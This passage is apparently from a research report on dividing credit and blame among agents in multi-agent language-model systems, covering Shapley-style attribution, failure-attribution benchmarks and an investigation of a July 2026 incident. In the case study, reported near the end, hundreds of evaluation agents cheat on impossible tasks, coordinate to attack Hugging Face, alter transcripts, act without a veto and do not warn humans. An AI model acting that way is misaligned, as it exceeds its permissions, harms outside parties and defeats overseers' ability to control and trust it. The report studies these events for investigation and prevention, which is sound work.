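If a rule that needs little computation picks out the same agents as one that needs much more, the extra computation may not be worthwhile. Lu and colleagues tested this on teams small enough to measure every coalition. The teams had four or five workers, plus an orchestrator in two of the designs, and all the agents used GPT-5.4.

The four benchmarks covered crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The four team designs were independent workers, workers who all shared their findings, workers who communicated only with an orchestrator, and workers who communicated with both an orchestrator and each other. For each combination of benchmark and team design, Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks to estimate attributions and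 200 others to check whether acting on them helped.

They also changed the agents in four ways: removing an agent, asking a model to imagine the agent's removal, replacing the agent's model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and giving the agent improved instructions.

#### Shapley, Owen and Myerson values

Lu and colleagues compared Shapley and Myerson values with *Owen values*, which divide credit first among groups of agents and then within each group. The groups were the orchestrator and the workers. Averaged over benchmarks and interventions, the rank correlations between the three rules ranged from 0.76 to 1.0.

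Much of this agreement was inevitable, because Myerson and Shapley values could differ only on the star, and Owen and Shapley values could differ only in the two designs with an orchestrator. Even on the star, Myerson and Shapley rankings matched when agents were absent, which is expected if a team without its orchestrator achieves nothing.

The informative cases are the eight stars in which an agent received a new model or new instructions. The correlation between their Myerson and Shapley rankings ranged from 0.37 to 1.00 and was below 0.5 in three of them, so the rules can disagree about a real team. But replacing a model usually had little effect (the median absolute Shapley value was 0.012), so many of the agents were nearly tied and a small difference could reorder them.

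#### Leave-one-out

The average correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The reduction was smallest for removal, at 2.2 to 3.3 times, because small teams use fewer tokens and leave-one-out tests only the largest teams. Running all four team designs once on the BrowseComp-Plus tasks cost $1,857 with leave-one-out and $4,165 when testing every coalition.

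The rules agreed most when the team could not work without one agent, such as the orchestrator or the only agent allowed to write code, because any reasonable rule will rank that agent first. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place and ranked the others, the correlation fell by an average of 0.113.

The rules disagreed most when agents were redundant. In WorkBench, two agents both handled customer records and email, and adding the second brought no gain. Leave-one-out gave most of the team scores near zero, while Shapley values gave agents credit for what they added to smaller teams. In the two designs without an orchestrator, the correlations between the two rules' scores were only 0.10 and 0.50. The problem in the payment run example therefore also occurs in a working system.

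Lu and colleagues then changed agents in the order given by each rule and measured the team's average success along the way. Leave-one-out's average was only 0.004 lower than Shapley's, compared with a typical score of 0.38. This is good evidence for using leave-one-out, which takes less computation, when the aim is to improve a team. It is weaker evidence about whether the rankings are right, because the average includes the scores of the unchanged team and the completely changed one, which are the same for every ranking.

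*Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of the work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports a similar conclusion about MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. The Product Manager was a veto player (the team failed without it), while the software-testing agent contributed almost nothing or did harm. In this hierarchical system, leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for Shapley values and for Banzhaf values, which give every coalition equal weight.

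#### The intervention mattered more than the rule

In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator did the most damage, with Shapley values from −0.16 to −0.34, but replacing its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The programming team's coder was also essential but left little to improve. Removing the coder had values of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two designs without an orchestrator, while giving it better instructions gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

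This makes it important to test the change that somebody plans to make. *HiveMind* chooses which agent's instructions to improve by calculating Shapley values from removals. When Lu and colleagues improved the one agent that this method selected, average success was 44.2%. Selecting the agent with a leave-one-out test of the new instructions raised average success to 48.0% and used 12% fewer tokens for attribution than the removal-based method. Selecting it with Shapley values calculated from the new instructions gave 49.1%, but leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens.

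Asking a model to imagine an agent's removal was a poor substitute for actually removing the agent. On PlanCraft, the imagined result was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asking the model for several answers or to revise its answer didn't reliably help. Some disagreement between imagined and real removals was unavoidable, since repeated real removals had a rank correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86 with one another.

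The imagined removals did work for independent programmers, where obviously nobody could solve a task without the coder. They also cost only about $27 for all the PlanCraft coalitions, compared with $705 for real removals. However, *Agent That Matters* had found that imagined removals increased token use, so the saving may depend on how the investigator sets up the question.

#### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

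Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses medical cases. They replaced each agent's model in turn and scored the team on diagnostic and medical ethics questions. The two rankings of agents were almost reversed. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, while replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

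A difference of 0.01 is one question on the 100-question accuracy test, so another set of questions could easily change the accuracy ranking. The follow-up is stronger evidence that the distinction was useful. Replacing the models of three agents that seemed to hurt the ethics score raised that score by 4 percentage points and preserved accuracy. Removing three agents instead, chosen by how their removal affected the ethics score, lowered the score by 4.6 points.

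### From agents to messages

Lu and colleagues averaged each agent's credit over many tasks, so their correlations don't carry over to messages in a single run. Two agents may be redundant on one task and both necessary on another, so each gets some credit on average, even under leave-one-out. A single run has no other tasks on which a redundant message could earn credit. A long trace also contains many more messages than a team has agents, and agents often repeat what they have read. Leave-one-out may therefore miss more in a single run than it did in these experiments.

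No published work appears to have computed Myerson values for messages. Li and colleagues test links only by leave-one-out. Yang, Mallick and colleagues calculate Shapley values only for agents. Jiang and colleagues mention Myerson's work as a precedent, but they also attribute contributions to agents.

To compute Myerson values for messages, an investigator would first need a graph of the messages, perhaps one that links each message to those its author had read. In the payment run, this graph would link both claims to the instruction. With coalition values from re-runs, the Myerson values would be 2/3 for the instruction and 1/6 for each claim, the same as the Shapley values. The main advantage of using Myerson values would be having fewer coalitions to evaluate. If 30 messages formed a chain, 465 coalitions would be enough, provided that separate parts of the chain contributed separately.

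For much larger systems, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) computes an *Aumann–Shapley value* for each agent without using coalitions. It describes each agent by a list of numbers, moves all the lists gradually from a baseline to their observed values, and adds up each agent's effect along the way. This method requires a smooth formula for the outcome, which an investigator with only text and re-runs doesn't have.

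The idea can still work if a message's probability of getting through replaces the numbers. Every message in the payment run gets through with the same probability *t*, which rises from 0 to 1. The instruction matters when at least one claim gets through, which has probability 2*t* − *t*² and averages 2/3 over all values of *t*. A claim matters when the instruction gets through and the other claim doesn't, which has probability *t*(1 − *t*) and averages 1/6. These averages are again the Shapley values, so an investigator can also estimate a message's Shapley value by choosing *t* at random and including each of the other messages with that probability.

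### Which rule is worth its cost

The first three rows below assume 20 runs per coalition. The sampled rows assume one run per coalition and enough orders that, by Hoeffding's bound, the error is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, either for one message or for all messages at once.

| Method | Runs for 10 messages | Runs for 30 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 220 | 620 |
| Every message and every pair | 1,120 | 9,320 |
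| Exact Shapley values | 20,480 | about 21 billion |
| Sampled Shapley value, one message | 5,904 | 5,904 |
| Sampled Shapley values, all messages | 52,734 | 175,863 |

The best way to find out which messages made a difference is to start with leave-one-out and then remove each group of messages that make the same claim. Removing every pair would also expose the two false claims in the payment run, but it would miss a claim that three agents made. Grouping the copies by reading the trace requires only one extra set of 20 runs per group.

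Shapley values are worth the computation when somebody needs shares that add up, for instance to divide a bill. Grouping repeated messages first stops repetition from distorting the shares and may reduce the number of players to ten or fewer. With more players than that, sampling is the only practical choice, and it can focus on the few messages whose shares are in dispute.

The Myerson value is rarely worth calculating from re-runs, because the measured values usually already include the network's effect. It makes sense for a long chain, after the investigator has checked a few disconnected coalitions and found that each one's value equals the sum of the values of its connected parts. The position value suits a small team with few links, when the investigator wants to know which channel to examine or close.

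Suppose an investigator has a budget of 2,000 runs for a trace of 30 messages. Leave-one-out uses 620, and removing five groups of similar messages uses another 100. The remaining 1,280 are enough to re-test the four largest effects with 160 new runs on each side of the comparison, which gives each effect a margin of error of at most about 0.11. The same 2,000 runs would cover only 64 random orders of all 30 messages, too few to distinguish most of the shares from zero.

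## Attributing from the transcript alone

Sometimes an investigator cannot re-run the system. The provider may have withdrawn the model, the tools may move real money, or the investigator may have only a log that another company exported. A person, a prompted language model, or a classifier trained on earlier failures then has to read the trace and name the responsible agent and step.

### The earliest decisive error

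Most of this work uses the target that Zhang, Yin and colleagues set in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as a formula. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would follow if the agent acting at step *i* had acted correctly. The responsible step is

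*i*\* = min{*i* : *Z*(τ̃⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0},

which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose the agents in the payment run act in the order Scout, Archivist, Coordinator, Executor. The table shows whether the payment still happens after each correction.

| Step corrected | Either claim is enough | Both claims are needed |
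|---|---|---|
| Scout's claim | Payment | No payment |
| Archivist's claim | Payment | No payment |
| Coordinator's instruction | No payment | No payment |
| Executor's payment | No payment | No payment |
| *Earliest decisive error* | *Coordinator's instruction* | *Scout's claim* |

In the original example, the answer is Coordinator, which followed its rule, rather than Scout or Archivist, which both made false claims. If Coordinator needs both claims, the answer changes to Scout, and Archivist is excluded only because it wrote second. Executor could have checked the approval, but it can't be the answer in either case because it acts last. If following a rule doesn't count as an error, the original run may have no decisive error.

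*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different definition, which takes the agents' duties into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the responsible step is the one where that agent missed it. For example, if only Scout makes a false claim and Coordinator is supposed to check approvals, the first definition selects Scout and the second selects Coordinator. Both answers are reasonable, so anyone using an automatic method should find out which definition its labels follow.

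Experts also disagree when they use the same definition. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, experts first labelled the failures independently, then settled the uncertain cases together. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps several experts' answers and their reasons. This approach seems better suited to a run like the payment example.

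### How often language models find the step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs labeled by experts. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where it went wrong, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of the benchmark. They used two groups of runs, one from automatically assembled teams, averaging 9 steps, and one from a hand-crafted system, averaging 29.

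| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long runs amounts to one run. But on long runs, even the best of these models identified the wrong step more often than the right one.

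A more structured procedure can get similar results from an older model. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, first finds the step where the failure becomes visible. A language model then maps which steps used information from which others. EMFA follows this map backward from the failure, then forward again to mark where each mistake entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It uses these findings to pick at most four possible causes, then asks the model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

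With GPT-4o, EMFA found the step in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the long ones. When Liao and colleagues removed the part that traces how errors spread, accuracy fell to 13.5% and 1.7%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.0% and 29.3% for a related method, CHIEF, although Liao and colleagues list only 45.6% for it on the short runs. EMFA's lead on the long runs is two runs out of 58, so it is hard to say which method is better.

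In EMFA's last stage, the model predicts what would have followed a repair without executing it. When Lu and colleagues compared the predicted effects of removing agents with the effects of actually removing them, the predictions were often wrong.

A trained classifier skips this reasoning. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a list of numbers, adds information about the steps around it and the same agent's other actions, and trains a network to score every step. The network found the responsible step in 63.3% of runs in a collection called TracerTraj, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier trained model and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a prompt.

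### What a fuller trace adds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. Its traces include each agent's inputs and a description of the system's setup. The best method that didn't re-run the system used an agent that could search the trace. This method identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the responsible step in 30.3%. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs and to 17% without the inputs or the setup description. Recording the inputs is therefore worthwhile even if nobody will re-run the system.

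These readers knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1%. Reading the whole trace at once also helped, giving 28.1% compared with 12.9% for a binary search that repeatedly halved the range of suspect steps.

Letting the agent re-run the system from the steps it suspected raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. But this score measures agreement with the experts' labels, so a re-run that proved an expert wrong would count as a mistake. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that re-runs add little.

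### Labels from planted errors

Causing the failure deliberately can avoid the need to rely on experts' opinions. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, plants an error there and lets the agents continue. The benchmark keeps the run only if it then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failed runs with known errors. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), only 1,750 of them are text-only runs with several agents. That paper leaves out the single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them.

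A planted error is more likely to have caused the failure than one an expert picked by reading the transcript. But a single continuation can fail by chance, as many of Luan and colleagues' unchanged repeats did, so keeping only the failed runs would include some that the planted error didn't cause. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers, even though the planted error is known.

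Planting an error can also leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of a single step, without the task or the other steps. In 311 runs of a text game from *Who&When Pro*, it found every planted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them after reading the whole run. In 3,276 runs of another system, the classifier found 95.2%. The planted steps may state the mistake plainly, or they may carry traces of how the experimenters planted it, and Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

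In the text game, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained language models on these labels, which scored 99.7% to 100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error and left the error in place, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the labels, fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points.

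Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a collection that mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own:

| Kind of failure | Classifier that sees one step | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| 55 natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two readers tie overall, but GPT-4.1 is far ahead on the natural failures, which matter more for investigating a real incident. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of task, because every coding failure in the test was planted. Xu and Gao did not test *ASCon*, so it is unclear how much of that network's lead depends on such clues.

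### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether small models name the wrong step because they can't find the error or because they find it but fail to report it. They trained *probes*, linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations at the end of each step and score how likely that step is to be responsible. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best prompt found the responsible step in 14.3% of the short Who&When runs and 7.1% of the long ones, while the probe found it in 47.6% and 28.6%.

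Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the model's answer. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on. Some heads concentrated on the responsible step, while others had more influence on the answer. Their method, *grafting*, takes a vote among the first group to pick a step, then adds that step to the signal from the second group. It raised the same model's accuracy to 30.2% on the short runs and 10.7% on the long ones.

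They conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. That may be true, but the probes learned from labelled failures and the prompted models did not. Xu and Gao's word classifier also learned from labelled failures, and it succeeded without comparing any steps. A probe might similarly learn what kind of step experts tend to select. A classifier trained only on the text would have been a useful comparison. Grafting is stronger evidence because it changes the model's own answer, although the researchers used labels to choose the first group of heads. Both techniques need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

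### Dividing credit without re-runs

A reader can also divide credit among several agents. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu do this with *Semantic Cooperative Games*, which calculates Shapley values from one recorded run. It works in five steps:

1. *Scoring.* A rubric lists the points that earn or lose marks in the output, with a weight for each.
2. *Splitting.* A language model splits the agents' outputs into separate claims and treats claims with the same meaning as one.
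3. *Tracing.* Starting from each scored claim, the model works backward to its sources. An agent may have introduced a claim, repeated it or derived it from others.
4. *Finding the smallest supporting sets.* The method lists the sets of agents whose work was enough to produce the scored claim, then discards any set that contains a smaller one.
5. *Sharing.* A coalition is worth the claim's weight if it contains one of the remaining sets, and nothing otherwise. The method computes Shapley values from these worths and adds them up over all the scored claims.

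The earlier example of an agent that rewrites a key fact without earning credit comes from a team of five:

| Agent | What it writes | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A background fact | None | 0 |
| B | The key evidence | None | 1/2 |
| C | A rewritten version of the evidence | B | 0 |
| D | A longer summary | A and B | 0 |
| E | The answer, the only scored claim | B | 1/2 |

The model might find two supporting sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The method discards {B, C, E} because it contains {B, E}. A coalition is then worth 1 if it includes both B and E. Whichever of the two joins later raises the coalition's value to 1, and each is equally likely to join later, so each gets 1/2.

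If E had worked from C's version instead, {B, C, E} would be the only set, and each of the three would get 1/3. So the result depends on which version E used. If E's input contained both versions and they mean the same thing, the text of the answer may not show which one E used.

The payment run presents a similar problem. If the model correctly identifies either claim as sufficient, the supporting sets are {Scout, Coordinator, Executor} and {Archivist, Coordinator, Executor}. Scout and Archivist get 1/12 each, and Coordinator and Executor get 5/12 each, the same as from re-runs. If the model instead infers that Coordinator needed both claims, the only supporting set is the whole team, and each agent gets 1/4. The messages are identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully can't settle which division is right unless the trace includes Coordinator's rule.

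### How close the shares come to Shapley values

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu tested the method on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked separately on different parts of each question, and the system then combined their answers. The baseline calculated exact Shapley values by scoring all seven combinations of agents.

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
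| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Asking a model for the shares directly | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Semantic Cooperative Games | 13.7 | 0.814 |

This is a saving of 85.7% in calls. With four agents, the saving rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

The paper also proves that the method's shares equal the classical Shapley values under three conditions: the value of a coalition depends only on which agents are in it, the trace shows everything that supports the output, and no agent's contribution hides another's or depends on the order in which the agents act. The medical test met these conditions by design, and it left out rubric items on which the scoring model gave inconsistent scores. The correlation of 0.814 was therefore obtained under favourable conditions.

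The conditions often fail when agents respond to one another. If Scout had said nothing, Archivist might have looked up the order and found no approval. The recorded run contains no evidence of what Archivist would have done.

The method made errors even in the favourable test. In one case, two agents each identified likely leishmaniasis, a skin disease, and either answer was enough, but the method credited only one of them. This is the most important kind of mistake when messages are redundant. In another case, the answer lost marks because no agent gave unconditional advice to seek immediate care, but the method wrongly concluded that some combinations of agents had met this requirement. Omissions are a natural weak point for a method that traces claims, because they leave no claim to trace.

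In a separate experiment, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu tested 160 links between claims by removing the later claim's supposed sources from an agent's input and having the agent write again. The later claim appeared in 95.8% of outputs with the original input, in 96.0% after a harmless rewording and in 2.1% after the removal. They counted 149 of the links as confirmed. This is good evidence that most of the links are real, but it doesn't show how many the method missed. It also doesn't establish an effect on the final outcome, because the experiment measured only the agent's next output.

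The links also vary with the model that does the tracing. When Jiang, Zhu and Zhu substituted four other models, the resulting rankings of agents correlated with the original ranking at 0.82 to 0.96. But for three of the four, less than 10% of the links found by either the substitute or the original model were found by both. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu attribute this to models splitting the same reasoning into larger or smaller pieces. The method may therefore rank agents fairly consistently while giving quite different accounts of which claims led to the outcome. This is a serious limitation for attributing the outcome to particular messages.

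### When contribution and failure impact part

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu also compared the shares with the damage caused by planting false content in each agent's work. Across four kinds of task, the average rank correlation was 0.868 for moderate or strong errors and 0.612 for weak ones. When they removed agents instead, the average correlation was 0.810.

They had designed these teams with clear roles, and later agents could not reconstruct missing material. In a chain of five agents, the agreement mostly disappeared. The last two agents combined and presented the others' work, so they earned little credit, but false content from either one ruined the result. In another team, several branches fed a final agent that only formatted the answer. That agent also earned little credit, but disrupting it caused a large loss.

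The two measures can also differ in an ordinary team. In the medical safety task, the agent that recommended what to do next received 22% of the credit but accounted for 78% of the combined loss from removing each agent in turn.

### When reading the transcript is enough

Reading the transcript takes a few model calls, while re-running the system may take hundreds of executions. Reading is still possible after a provider has withdrawn the model, and it can't repeat an action from the original run, such as sending a payment. It also suits questions about what happened in the recorded run, such as whose figures appear in the final answer.

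Some causal conclusions need no re-run either. Archivist's message can't have affected the payment if nobody read it or if it arrived after the payment. If the payment form required an account number that appeared in only one message, withholding that message would very probably have stopped the payment. These conclusions are reliable because they depend on access and timing, so nobody has to guess how a model would have responded to different text.

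Most claims about influence require such a guess. A false claim may come before a payment and closely match the reason given for it without having made any difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard therefore requires evidence from an executed intervention. Without one, the safest use of a transcript is to rule messages out and list the remaining possible causes. For the payment run, a fair report would list both false claims and the instruction, and say that the messages don't show whether one claim alone would have been enough.

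An investigator could test how far to trust a reader by using natural failures from the same system that can still be re-run. The reader names a message in each run. The investigator then replaces that message in one set of re-runs and a randomly chosen message in another. If replacing the named messages prevents many more failures than replacing the random ones, the reader is finding causes at least some of the time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly scores diagnoses by whether an intervention works when replayed, and notes that an effective intervention need not target the earliest cause.

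The test should also replace groups of messages that make the same claim. Otherwise, a reader that correctly picked one of two redundant claims would seem to be wrong. The investigator can also borrow a check from Xu and Gao by showing the reader only one step at a time. If the reader's accuracy barely changes, it probably isn't comparing that step with the rest of the run, and good results on planted errors are weak evidence of how it will do on a real incident.

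## Using an attribution to hold someone to account

An engineer who blames the wrong message usually just wastes time, but a court or an insurer that does so may make somebody pay for a harm they did little to cause. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the methods because the harm was real and OpenAI kept an unusually full record of the messages.

### How the attack spread through the message board

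For METR's investigation, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first post, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent passed on its notes. The new agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, though this estimate is uncertain. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had at some point received work that descended from its assignments.

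But this coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the attack. The attack grew out of a post on 9 July in which the board's founder asked whether anyone had access to a Hugging Face dataset. Another agent took up the search and posted what it found the next day. Early on 11 July, that agent got further into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its work, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

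### What stood in the way of a test

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers. Without the model, nobody could re-run the attack with a post changed. If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, a court might be able to order re-runs, but no one has published any.

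Even with the model, the investigators would have needed too many re-runs. One for each message or file would mean 70,000 re-runs, and 20 with and 20 without each message or file would mean 2.8 million. Each re-run would have to restart hundreds of agents, many of which originally ran for days, and give them a simulated Hugging Face to attack. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits just to analyse the record.

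They also had to decide what counted as a message. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but around 87% were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Since splitting a message changes Shapley values, an investigator who treated every entry as a player would get shares that depended heavily on the board's length limit.

The communication graph would not have helped to divide the credit, because the Myerson value equals the Shapley value on a board that every agent can read and post on. An investigator could link each agent only to the agents that read its posts, and METR's team matched many posts to their readers. But if some agents had been absent, the others might have read different posts.

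Some of the agents' work was also redundant. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before the founder's first post, even though that post looks like the origin of everything that followed. Later, two agents independently introduced personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. Withholding the founder's first post might therefore have delayed the agents' cooperation without preventing it, and the post's leave-one-out effect on the attack could well be close to zero.

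### What the investigators could still establish

The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace them to their senders in the transcripts. They identified the agent responsible for 99 of them and the exact sending action for 93. This let them establish who wrote what, who read it and what the reader did next. The order of events also rules out some explanations. For instance, the early coordinator sent its assignments about the attack only after the attack had begun, so they cannot have started it.

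A language model also labelled the reasons that 100 agents stated in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 cited an interest in how the test was scored and only 25 cited a direct assignment. This suggests that most of the agents joined without an order, but the investigators did not check the labels carefully, and an agent's stated reason may not be what changed its behaviour.

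The investigators estimated which messages mattered by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each reading of a message changed what the reader did. They scored each message by adding up the squares of its ratings, so one rating of 5 counted as much as 25 ratings of 1. This is a simple way to find influential posts, but it doesn't measure their contribution to the attack. The highest-scoring post on the board belonged to a different project, and a message that stopped an agent from doing harm could score as highly as one that led an agent to do it.

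On 4 July, agents' heavy use of a shared software repository caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. It paused several evaluations and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages earlier agents had left. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were again communicating through the repository. Erasing the old messages had not prevented this, so the conditions that remained probably mattered more than anything in those messages.

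The other event came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents that a model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The drop is consistent with the coordinators having mattered, but many other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators.

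### What a causal share leaves out

Suppose re-runs had been possible and had given one post a share of 0.3. Someone would still have to decide whether any person or company had acted wrongly, and the share contains little of the information they would need.

An attribution doesn't reflect *knowledge*. In one version of the payment run, Scout's developer knew that Scout sometimes invented approvals and sold it anyway. In another, Scout was well tested but a skilled forger deceived it. The coalition values are the same, so Scout gets 1/12 in both. A degree of blame takes into account what an agent believed, but the question here is what its developer knew.

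The attribution also leaves out *control* and *duty*. Executor gets 5/12 whether its owner could easily have added a second check or had rented Executor from a supplier that allowed no changes. Coordinator gets 5/12 whether its job was to verify approvals or only to pass them on.

#### Messages that nobody sent

The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six agents that briefly considered doing so, but none that tried. A method that withholds or replaces recorded messages cannot test the effect of these missing warnings, because there are no such messages to withhold or replace.

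An investigator could include the missing warnings in the attribution by treating each agent's silence as a player. Suppose that a warning from any one of the 700 attacking agents would have stopped the attack. If the investigator divides the harm among these silences alone, each gets a Shapley value of 1/700, although each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. If only three of the agents had a way to reach a human, those three silences would get 1/3 each. Some agents wrote that they had no user to notify. The shares therefore depend on who could have given a warning and who was supposed to, and the investigator has to settle both before calculating them.

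Agents can also treat silence as permission. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan, said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead when no veto came. In another, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea, and the first did not send the email. An investigator who examined only messages that led to harm would miss both the lack of a veto in the first case and the useful veto in the second.

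#### The norm in the comparison message

A replacement message usually contains an assumption about what the agent should have done. Suppose that Coordinator's instruction leads to a payment 90% of the time, and the investigator tries three replacements:

| Replacement for "Pay this order" | Payments | Effect of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 5% | 0.85 |
| "Pay only after looking up the approval" | 10% | 0.80 |
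| "Scout and Archivist report an approval" | 80% | 0.10 |

The second replacement assumes that Coordinator had to insist on a check, and the third assumes that it only had to report accurately what it had received. Even silence assumes that Coordinator was free to send nothing. In a dispute, the investigator should take the replacement from a written source of the duty, such as a contract or the agent's instructions. If the parties disagree about that duty, the investigator should show how the result changes under each party's version.

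#### Causes that were never players

According to METR, an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets in OpenAI's test were impossible to attack in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Many agents also inferred from a research paper that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI used no such grader. The shared repository connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

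If these conditions stay the same in every coalition, the messages divide the entire harm among themselves and the conditions get nothing. The payment run shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the payment also required a missing approval check, which the system's owner could have installed. Adding the missing check as a fifth player changes the shares as follows:

| Player | Agents only | With the missing check |
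|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Archivist | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Coordinator | 5/12 | 3/10 |
| Executor | 5/12 | 3/10 |
| Missing check | not counted | 3/10 |

The owner's omission goes from no share to 30%, though nothing about the run has changed.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. In the third case, the report argues that the harm can be attributed only to the whole set of agents. (A Shapley calculation would still give each agent a number.) The report therefore recommends assigning accountability in advance to people in named roles, such as the system's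 owner or whoever approves its actions.

### What shares are still good for

Someone who wants to prevent the next harm can use causal effects without deciding who was at fault. In the payment run, Coordinator's instruction is the one to block, even if Scout's developer was careless and Coordinator's was not. On OpenAI's board, the rapid response to a single post suggests that a monitor should watch for sudden changes in what many agents are doing. The events of early July also suggest that erasing messages is a poor substitute for keeping the agents apart.

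The same evidence can help decide who should have acted. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the principle of placing liability on whoever could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose that one order in 1,000 leads to an unauthorised payment of €6,000, an average loss of €6 per order. If looking up every approval costs €1 per order and prevents 90% of these payments, the check saves €5.40 for each euro spent. This is a strong argument that the company able to install the check should have done so. The argument uses the measured effect of the check, not the Shapley share of any message.

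### How courts apportion a harm

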